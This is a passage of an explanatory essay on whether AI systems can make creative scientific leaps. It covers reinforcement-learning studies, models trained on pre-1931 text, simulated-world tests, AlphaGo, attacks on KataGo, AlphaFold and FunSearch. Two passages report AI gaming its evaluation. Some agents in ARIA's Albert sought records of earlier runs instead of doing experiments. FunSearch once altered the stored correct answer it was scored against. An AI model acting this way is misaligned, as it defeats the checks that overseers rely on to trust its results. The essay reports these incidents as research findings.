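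Imitation may help by showing a model rare methods. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the methods in a large set of solutions to mathematics problems, and identified 138, a few common and many rare. Larger sets of solutions covered more of the rare methods, and models trained to imitate these larger sets used rare methods more often and solved more problems outside mathematics. Imitation generalised as well as reinforcement learning when both used the same number of sample solutions.

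The starting scores in the curriculum experiment are also strangely low. A DeepSeek model with eight billion weights solved none of the questions from a 2024 competition on its first attempt, although Wu and colleagues measured 31% on the same competition for a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion. The test may have held the starting models back, for example by limiting the length of answers, so some of the improvement may have come from recovering skills they already had. Ordinary reinforcement learning also worked in at least one case, raising a model's pass@256 on the 2025 competition from 12% to 37%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

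### Changing the strategy

A creative leap may need a new method and not just a longer chain of known steps. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems by Sun and colleagues, tests this separately. It adapts Boden's three kinds of creativity into three kinds of generalisation:

- *Exploratory*: the model applies a skill it has practised to harder problems of the same type.
- *Compositional*: the model has practised two skills separately and must use them together.
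- *Transformative*: the familiar method no longer works well, and the model must find a different one.

A well-known example of a change of method is summing the numbers from 1 to 100 by grouping them into 50 pairs that each add up to 101, instead of adding them one by one.

Reinforcement learning greatly improved the skills that models practised, often raising accuracy above 69%. Models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed on problems that required combining them. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. This is the most direct evidence in the dispute that closed-ended practice does not by itself produce new methods.

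The result dates from 2025 and should not be taken as a description of today's best systems. Since then, the system that refuted Erdős's conjecture has combined skills at a very high level, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from the text it was trained on.

### Skills with no usable parts

In all of the successful experiments, the model either already had the parts of the new skill or received help from a teacher. No one has tested what happens when it has neither, and the usual way of choosing training problems excludes this case. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts, and they left their smaller models out of the graph-problem experiments because those models solved none. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting computation, but such experiments provide little evidence about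 the hardest kind of discovery. A direct test would remove a concept, such as negative numbers, from all of a small model's pretraining text, and then reward the model for solving problems that need that concept.

Even Kekulé's ring and Einstein's idea of 1907 combined familiar parts, so it is unclear how often a skill has no usable parts. If most leaps use familiar parts, the hard part is choosing the right combination from an enormous number. Making each step more reliable helps with that choice only if some attempt occasionally gets it right, so that the verifier can reward it.

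It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the strongest models. The experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and some training runs were short, lasting just 100 steps in Wang and colleagues' experiment. In Wu and colleagues' comparisons, models with 14 billion weights gained or lost the ability to solve very few questions, partly because they could already solve most of them before training. Easy tests therefore leave little room to detect new abilities in stronger models.

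On long tasks, a strong model may gain much more from reinforcement learning than a weak one. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step argument about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Testing this in the leading systems would require access to their versions from before reinforcement learning, which developers rarely release.

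## Tests that hide a known discovery or invent new laws of nature

Researchers have tried two ways to test whether a model can make a discovery that they already know about but the model has not read about. Some train a model only on texts from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Others put a model in a simulated world with made-up laws of nature for it to discover.

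### The 1911 proposal and the Einstein Test

Hassabis offered passing the 1911 test as a sign of artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of people. According to IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), a transcript of his conversation at the Indian Institute of Science that February, he thought the systems of the time would fail and that success was a few years away. The test is a very severe one for general intelligence, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed it.

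To test Zahavy's claim that a language model must fail at the leap itself, the training library would have to end before Einstein's 1907 paper on the equivalence principle. A complete library of 1911 would contain that paper and the 1911 paper in which he used the principle to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A model trained on it would already have the premise and would only need to find the geometry and the equations.

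Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, had proposed a similar test a year before Hassabis. By May 2026 it had a fuller protocol:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure to the testers.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical discovery and assembles the knowledge of the time, leaving out everything later. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test.
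3. The testers describe the problem that scientists faced, without pointing to clues that only hindsight makes important.
4. Human experts act as the system's research assistants. If it asks for an experiment that people of the time could have done, they supply the results.

The system passes if it produces a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one, and fails if it gives up or insists on a wrong answer. The protocol doesn't specify how much time the system gets or how many discoveries it has to make.

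The third step is harder than it sounds. One suggested prompt for special relativity is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. This gives away part of the answer, because time dilation was a consequence of the theory and nobody had observed it in 1905.

### What models trained on old texts have produced

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. According to 张's summary of a report in the journal *Nature*, Hla described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light carries its energy in separate portions. But the model did not develop the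 idea, and most of its other answers were failures that only sounded like old physics books.

Even the good answer may have come from the training data. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes described X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the ether, so the model could have read almost the same words. Einstein's proposal also tied the energy of each portion of light to the light's frequency, as in Planck's formula. That link explains why brighter light frees more electrons without making them faster, which a remark about pulses does not explain.

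General relativity poses the same problem. In the 1870s the mathematician William Clifford suggested, in English, that the motion of matter is really a change in the curvature of space. A model that described gravity as curvature might be repeating him. The Einstein Test's requirement of a formally equivalent theory is a good safeguard, because Clifford had no equations for gravity.

Hla also put Einstein's thought experiment about the lift in his model's prompt, so a correct answer would have shown that the model could draw conclusions from Einstein's premise, but not that it could have come up with the premise.

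Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They suggest testing whether such a model can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer Alan Turing described in 1936. They do not report any such test.

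Levine and colleagues come closest to such a test with a programming task. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts per problem. The models solved a few problems, and larger models did slightly better. All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, one of the models, Talkie, saw a program that shifts each letter five places forward in the alphabet and wrote one that shifts it back, by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but with 100 attempts, a one-character change could also be luck.

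A model with a 1930 cutoff does not necessarily answer like a well-informed person of 1930. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks…* reports that Talkie, when asked about the world in 2026, predicted that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days. The training texts span many decades, and the model does not always distinguish what was current in 1930 from what was long out of date.

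### How later knowledge gets in

Modern text can get into a collection of old documents when an old book has a modern introduction or a library catalogue gives the wrong date. Scanning software based on language models also sometimes inserts modern facts into the text it transcribes. Levine and colleagues used a program that looks for telltale word sequences to filter out documents that seemed too recent. Talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, and 张 reports that it sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s.

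Even an excellent filter leaves a lot of later text in a very large training set. If one token in 100,000 came from later sources, Talkie would have trained on 2.6 million of them, or about 20 books, and one popular introduction to relativity would be enough to spoil the 1911 test.

Later knowledge can also enter a model when developers train it to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues took example exchanges from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but then used a modern Claude model to judge Talkie's answers. After this training, an earlier version of Talkie began answering in lists, a modern style.

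Luo, Shinnick and colleagues were stricter in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, after removing library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes. For the conversation training, they allowed only answers that used words from a pre-1913 passage or a short list of common words such as "the".

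To check the cutoff, Luo and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. TypewriterLM assigned lower probabilities to events after 1913, whereas a modern Llama model's probabilities changed little across the centuries. This is good evidence that TypewriterLM lacks most later knowledge. But a single leaked book on relativity would hardly affect an average over thousands of events, and Luo and colleagues say that removing every leak remains difficult.

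### Why failure may only reflect a weak model

Old libraries contain little text by the standards of modern training, so the models trained on them are weak. Luo and colleagues tested several of these models on difficult school science questions. Most of the questions have four possible answers, so guessing gets about a quarter of them right.

| Model | Latest training text | Weights | Correct answers |
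|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model, listed as GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 52% |

These are the versions before conversation training. Hla's model did no better than guessing, so its failure to find quantum mechanics is hardly surprising.

Some of the questions assume knowledge from after 1930, which makes the comparison unfair. To measure this effect, Levine and colleagues trained a model with the same design and amount of computation as Talkie, but on text from the web. This model did better on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. They suspect the rest comes from the choice of subjects in old texts and from scanning errors. In one experiment, training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only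 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

Modern models even do better on questions about the past. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent earlier periods. On its knowledge questions, two versions of Talkie scored 20 and 23, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. Human judges did find Talkie's writing style slightly more authentic.

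The choice of texts also handicaps TypewriterLM in a test about physics. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13% of its training text, although its library books also include science. Both collections are almost entirely in English, while Einstein wrote in German and much of the geometry he needed was in German, French or Italian. An English-only library from 1911 might therefore omit, by accident, both the equivalence principle and the mathematics needed to turn it into a theory.

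Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026. Reinforcement learning on mathematics known in 1911, with a proof checker verifying the model's work, might strengthen it without teaching it any later physics.

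### Disguising the answer

Researchers can also test a strong model that has probably read the answer, if they make the answer hard to recognise. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms of their field, so that the model has to work out the solution from first principles. But a model may still recognise a famous problem from its structure.

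*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment on how much hiding names affects a model's answers. A model with 20 billion weights saw pairs of rival explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence. Three pairs came from history, and two were invented as controls. One pair set Einstein's account of fast-moving bodies against Hendrik Lorentz's, which relied on the ether. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials when it saw the real names. When the researchers replaced every name but left the statistics in place, it chose correctly in only 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

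The paper interprets the results as the model recalling history rather than judging the theories, but the individual results complicate this. The model was right about Einstein and Lorentz in all 12 trials even with the names replaced, so it either recognised the theories anyway or judged them correctly. On the two invented cases, replacing the names reduced its accuracy from 83% to 25%. The model had no history to recall there, so meaningful names must help in some other way. Removing technical words can therefore make a problem harder to understand as well as harder to recognise.

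*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and Gao, 2026) tests whether a model can predict a paper's main idea from the earlier papers on which it was built. The researchers collected 17,000 examples from eight fields and used reinforcement learning to train a model with four billion weights, rewarding it for ideas similar to the real ones. A separate model, trained to predict which abstracts get more citations, ranked the trained model's ideas above the base model's in 68% of comparisons. But the researchers had already chosen which papers to combine, which is often the hard part of a combinational discovery.

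There is little need to disguise a discovery that was published after a model's training ended. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) tests models on such results and counts a discovery only if the model's output exactly matches the later result. Models made more discoveries if more of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

A rule from statistics helps to explain this. If a naturalist has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species seen so far, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species the naturalist hasn't seen. Similarly, many facts that appear only once suggest that many more remain to be found, and a well-calibrated model should leave some probability for them. One explanation of why models make up false facts uses the same reasoning, so a tendency to discover and a tendency to invent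 falsehoods may be closely linked. However, an exact match is possible only if the researchers have already fixed the form of the answer, so the method suits discoveries that fill a gap in a known pattern better than it suits new theories.

### Simulated worlds with hidden laws

If researchers make up the laws of a world, the answer cannot be in a model's training data, even if that data includes the whole internet. Researchers can therefore use the test on strong models.

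A simulated world can also test whether a model that predicts well has found the underlying law. Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics several virtual solar systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from them, but 张 reports that it arrived at a different incorrect law of gravity for each system.

Albert, an experiment by the British research-funding agency ARIA, let models carry out their own investigations. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world had three to six simulated instruments and about five hidden rules that do not hold on Earth.

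Albert divides the work among several roles, all played by a language model. An explorer makes the first measurements. A theorist then proposes hypotheses and experiments, a director chooses which hypothesis to test, and a technician runs the experiment. If the records grow too long, a chronicler summarises them. The cycle repeats until the director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, so these figures will probably soon be out of date.

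The scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. If a model has a 40% chance of finding each of five rules, it finds two per run on average, but the best of three runs averages about 2.9. ARIA also didn't penalize wrong rules, so a theory with two correct rules and ten false ones scored the same as one with only the two correct ones. However, partly correct rules received no credit.

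In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing experiments. ARIA then isolated the runs from each other. It also raises the concern that if language models help design the worlds, the rules may suit the way these models think.

Albert is good evidence that models can find rules they have never read by planning experiments and learning from the results, but much weaker evidence that they can form new concepts. ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training data, so outsiders cannot tell how strange they are. Even in a world unlike ours, where gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, a model could find the law by trying different exponents, which would be exploratory creativity.

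### Which results would count for or against a leap

Rediscovering a later theory would be strong evidence that a model trained on old texts had made a creative leap if the model started without the crucial premise, the prompt mentioned only puzzles that people of the time recognised, and the model produced a worked-out theory. For general relativity, the result would be convincing if the model derived the extra drift in Mercury's orbit without adding a number to fit it, but not if it only made a vague remark about curved space.

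The examiners must also avoid picking out the right answer for the model. Suppose a model writes 1,000 explanations of the photoelectric effect and one is right. A modern reader would spot it at once, but a physicist in 1900 would have had 1,000 theories to check. The test should therefore require the model to choose one theory, or a very small number, using only the evidence available at the time.

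A model's failure to make a leap is informative only if the model is otherwise capable. One way to check is to test it on more ordinary discoveries made after its cutoff. If it made many of these but never one that needed a new premise, that would be evidence that it can't make leaps. Another check is to give the model the missing premise and see whether it can derive the rest. Hla's model mostly failed even with the lift in its prompt, so its results are weak evidence about whether a stronger model could have thought of the lift.

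A stronger test in a simulated world would require the model to invent a quantity that no instrument measures and no instruction mentions. Suppose objects of the same weight and material sometimes attract and sometimes repel each other because they carry a hidden property. A modern model would probably borrow the concept of electric charge, which would make the puzzle fairly easy. It is hard to design a law that no familiar concept fits, because the designers have to use familiar concepts to think of it. A computer could generate laws at random, but most would probably be too messy to have a simple theory.

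Shalyt and colleagues recommend both designs. They say that if AI systems passed such tests but found no comparable theories about the real world, one possible explanation would be that the era of simple, experimentally testable theories is over. They think it is too early to conclude this, but if it were true, the obstacle would lie in physics rather than in the AI systems.

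## What specialised systems have discovered in games, biology and algorithms

For about ten years, specialised AI systems have been finding things that nobody knew. These findings are more direct evidence about creative leaps than tests that hide a known discovery from a model. Most of these systems are narrow. They differ in what they learned from, how they searched and what checked their results, and these differences explain much of what they found and missed.

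### Move 37

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, and Go players learn from an early age to play it only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who led the project, said that shocked players thought the operator might have made a mistake (quoted in *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). AlphaGo won the game, and players now consider the move reasonable.

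AlphaGo had first learned to predict people's moves from records of human games. This model of human play gave move 37 a probability of about one in 10,000. But the model only suggested where to look. A second network estimated who would win from a given position, and a tree search tried out possible continuations. In simplified form, the search always examines next the move with the highest score:

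score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average estimated result of the move so far, P is the model's probability for the move, N is how often the search has examined the position, n is how often it has tried this move, and c is a constant. Suppose a natural move has a P of 0.5, a strange one has a P of 0.0001, and both have the same Q. The search tries the natural move about 5,000 times before it tries the strange one once. If that one trial gives a good estimated result, the strange move's Q rises and the search returns to it. A move that people would almost never play can therefore be within the effective support of a program that examines enough continuations.

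The rules of Go had always allowed a shoulder hit on the fifth line, so in Boden's terms the move was exploratory. It was arguably transformational for human Go, because it broke a convention that teachers had passed on for generations. AlphaGo had learned that convention and so gave the move a low probability, but its search selected the move anyway. The program's goal, legal moves and method of search stayed the same.

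Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which AlphaGo's model also gave about a one in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo then made several poor moves. Searching mainly the likely moves saves a lot of computation, but it leaves a program badly prepared for a good move that its model rates as unlikely.

### How self-play leaves human games behind

AlphaGo Zero, a version from 2017, learned without any human games. It started with random moves and repeated four steps:

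1. The current network plays against itself. Before each move, a tree search examines continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
2. The rules determine who won.
3. Training brings the network's first guesses closer to the choices of the search, and its estimates of the winner closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network plays the next batch of games.

The training distribution changes during self-play even though the rules stay fixed, because each network's games become the examples for the next one. Suppose a network plays a certain move once in 10,000 times, and each round of training doubles the odds of that move. After 13 rounds, the network plays it about 45% of the time. It then gets plenty of practice in the positions that follow, which were almost absent from the training data at first, and can discover further unusual moves there. If two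 moves each have a probability of one in 10,000, a player that imitates people makes both in a row only once in 100 million times, but self-play can make the sequence routine.

Silver describes AlphaGo Zero's training as millions of tiny discoveries stacked on top of each other. Over 40 days, the system found the standard corner openings that people had refined over many generations, then dropped some of them for previously unknown ones that professionals now study. The standard openings were psychologically creative (new to the system) and the later ones historically creative (new to everyone), although the same process produced both.

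AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, learned chess entirely from self-play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still identify many human chess concepts in the activity of its network. A system can therefore form concepts that are not labelled in its training data, at least when those concepts help it win.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

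Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. To find one, they took positions where AlphaZero's search rated one line of play clearly above another. They looked for a direction that involved as few of the network's units as possible and along which activity was higher in the higher-rated line at every step.

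To remove concepts already familiar to human players, the researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and compared its activity. In one late layer, the activity varied in 7,857 independent directions for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, although the positions were about equally varied. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from human games. This is a reasonable test of whether an idea is missing from human play, but a grandmaster may know an idea and rarely get to use it.

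Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before their lessons and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four had the same kind of lesson, and the later puzzles may have been easier, so the improvement is not conclusive. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the researchers say only that their results suggest an improvement.

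In one example, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn into attacking it, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had moved it directly. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, and in one line this let White give up the queen several moves later for only a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Schut and colleagues point out that people already knew how to provoke pawns with bishops. They think the new element may be the planned queen sacrifice, which brought a lasting advantage rather than a quick win. More generally, the concepts often combined known ideas in ways that went against the usual principles of chess.

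### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

KataGo is a publicly available Go program that, like AlphaGo Zero, learns from self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Training the attacker took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

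The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker is a poor Go player, and human amateurs see the danger and beat it easily. Yet the attacker beats KataGo even when KataGo searches far more than it needs to surpass any human.

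| Search by KataGo (visits per move) | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on good home equipment. Extra search helps only slowly, probably because the search uses the network to evaluate positions, and the network evaluates the ring wrongly. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also works against several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

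In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start a small share of its training games, 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original attacker gradually stopped winning, but a retrained version again won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences against newly trained attackers:

- *Practice with ring positions*: KataGo's network of December 2023 had a year of this practice and still lost 65% of its games at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board* reports that this fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. But another attacker, which used a larger and longer ring, won 56% of its games against the network of May 2024, even at 65,536 visits.
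- *Repeated attack and defence*: after nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training, the defender could beat all but the latest of these attackers. A newly trained attacker then won 81% of its games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's computation.
- *A different kind of network*: the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design based on attention. It lost to ring attacks too.

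They also found an attack that needs no ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits.

Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play. When a program plays only against itself, both sides can share a mistake that neither knows how to exploit. Ring fights also vary in many ways, including the size of the ring and the state of the stones inside it, and practice with some kinds did not prepare KataGo for others. Although self-play had led KataGo to positions that appear in no human game, it had not taught the program to handle ring fights that a novice can learn to handle in a few minutes.

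The attacker, itself a narrow system with a fixed goal, discovered a weakness that people had apparently missed despite playing against KataGo and studying its games since 2019. Much the same training method produced both the weakness and the strategy that exploits it. The main difference was the opponent, which determined what positions came up in training.

### AlphaFold and the altered binding sites

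A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind program, predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence. It learned from structures that scientists had measured. It also uses similar proteins from other species as clues, because parts of the chain that change together during evolution often touch. AlphaFold 3 and several similar programs also predict how a small molecule, such as a drug, attaches to a protein.

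On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of molecules within two ångströms of the correct position, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* gives a success rate of 93% when the program is also given the location of the binding site. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier studies in which drug searches based on AlphaFold 2's predicted structures found about as many new binding molecules, of about the same quality, as searches based on measured structures.

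The programs might have learned the physics of binding, or they might only recognise proteins that resemble those in their training data. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this by altering binding sites so that the molecule should no longer bind. In a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, they replaced every amino acid that touched the ATP with glycine, the smallest one. This removed most of the forces that held the ATP in place, but all four programs still put the ATP in the same pocket. The researchers then used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should have filled the pocket. Two programs still left the ATP entirely inside, and several predictions contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

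Masters and colleagues repeated the test with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes, each a protein with an attached molecule. In more than half of the cases it had originally got right, the program kept the molecule in the same position after the researchers disrupted the binding site. The expected results in these tests come from chemical reasoning, not from measurements of the altered proteins. However, when the researchers made a sugar molecule progressively bulkier and less able to form bonds with its protein, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the pocket, and a program called Chai-1 did so at once. The programs have therefore learned something about binding, but they rely heavily on familiar patterns.

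Tests on new proteins and molecules support this. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 2,600 complexes published after the programs' training data ended. The less a complex resembled those in the training data, the less accurate the predictions were. The programs usually found the right pocket but had trouble predicting how an unfamiliar molecule sits in it. A newer program, Boltz-2, was trained on more than 25,000 additional entries. These made more of the test cases familiar, but accuracy on the unfamiliar ones did not seem to improve.

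AlphaFold cannot extend its training data as a Go program can, because only a laboratory can confirm a new protein structure, while the rules of Go determine the result of any game with very little computation. AlphaFold 2 did train on some of its own confident predictions, but without any check that they were correct. The measured structures mostly show molecules that bind to proteins, so the programs had few examples of molecules that do not. AlphaFold's predictions are new and valuable, but the evidence does not show that it has found new principles of biology.

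### Programs that write better programs

Multiplying two 2-by-2 tables of numbers, called matrices, normally takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated the search for such methods as a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts something from the array and corresponds to one multiplication in the method, and the aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor trained on its own games and on artificial problems with known solutions, and its results were verified with simple arithmetic. It found a method with 47 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices in a number system with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0.

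FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), also from DeepMind, work differently. They rely on broadly trained language models, so they are not narrow systems, but the tasks are closed-ended. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, it keeps a population of programs and improves them in a loop:

1. The language model receives some of the better programs and writes a changed version.
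2. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs the new program and scores it.
3. High-scoring programs join the population and become the starting point for further changes.

This is the combination of mutation and selection that Ord describes in evolution. A language model makes much better changes to a program than random ones, most of which would break it. The model doesn't have to succeed often, because the evaluator discards its failures.

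FunSearch's best-known result concerns the *cap set problem*. The problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, without including three that form a line. Three points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. In two dimensions, the answer is four of the nine points. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest known set contained 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

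The language model wrote short programs that gave each point a priority, and a fixed procedure used these priorities to build a set, so the system did not search for the points directly. A short program can express a pattern that would be hard to see in a list of 512 points. Dharna and colleagues quote Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, as saying that the team's language models were simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem. He attributes the creativity to a long series of small improvements.

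The researchers contributed the next idea. When they read FunSearch's code for a variant of the problem, they noticed that it treated coordinates four places apart in the same way. They generalised this pattern, guessing that larger sets with the same symmetry existed, and limited the search to them. This led to the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound on the maximum size of cap sets.

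AlphaEvolve has since overtaken both AlphaTensor and FunSearch. It can rewrite whole programs, whereas FunSearch changed a single function. In 2025 it found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Strassen's method uses 49, and AlphaTensor had not improved on that for complex numbers. The record applies only to this small size, and mathematicians have long known faster methods for very large matrices. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a freely available system that later matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

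Using such systems can also take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Some of the difficulty therefore moves from solving the problem to designing the evaluator.

### Who changes the rules

One of the best candidates for a creative leap by a narrow system comes from a quantum optics program that had no training data. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote it in 2014 to assemble virtual experiments at random from standard laboratory parts, such as lasers, crystals and beam splitters. A simulator calculated what each experiment would do to photons, the particles of light. The program searched for complex forms of entanglement, in which measurements of different photons are linked in ways that classical physics cannot explain. It also added useful experiments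 to its toolbox so that later experiments could include them as single parts.

Krenn gave the program two crystals and expected each to produce one pair of photons. Each pair could be in three linked states, so he thought the entanglement could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later, the program had found a setup with ten. In its setup, all four photons came from one crystal or all four came from the other, in a quantum superposition of the two possibilities, so the crystal they came from became another property that could be entangled.

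Leonhard Mandel's research group had used a similar technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn did not know about it, and nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement. The result seems to meet the definition of a creative leap because it was valuable and used a method nobody had applied to the problem. Krenn says that none of the paper's authors invented its theoretical idea, but they recognised what the program had found and extended it to many other experiments. They also noticed that the number of possible arrangements grew as 1, 1, 6, 6240, a sequence known from graph theory, which led to further discoveries.

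Krenn's program enlarged its toolbox, but Krenn chose the original parts, the simulator and the kind of result to look for. People also changed the task in the other cases. FunSearch's researchers restricted its search to symmetric sets, and KataGo's developer added rings to its training games. In an experiment at a fusion reactor, a program learned to hold the hot plasma steady with magnetic coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. This worked but put a lot of strain on the machine, so the researchers took away the program's control of those coils and retrained it.

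The nearest to an exception was a case of cheating, in which FunSearch once found where the computer stored the correct answer that its results had to match, and changed that answer to make it easier to reach. A program can easily change rules it has access to, as Boden had observed, but the change is only creative if the new rules are worth having. None of these systems had a way to judge that. Their record is strong evidence of exploratory creativity, but we can infer little from it about whether AI could change the rules well, because nobody designed these systems to do that.

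## Open mathematical problems solved by broadly trained models in 2026

In 2026, AI systems settled a series of open mathematical problems, including some of the most famous. The tasks were closed-ended, since each problem had a fixed statement and a proof checker such as Lean could confirm a solution. But unlike AlphaZero or AlphaFold, the systems were language models trained on text from many fields. Nobody knew the answers beforehand, so the models could not have read them, which is the main risk in tests that hide a known discovery. We can judge whether a result was a creative leap by asking who chose the problem, who chose the approach, and whether experts found a new idea in the solution.

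### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An ordinary square grid gives nearly 2n pairs. Erdős found finer grids that do slightly better, with a number of pairs that grows as

n^(1 + c / log log n)

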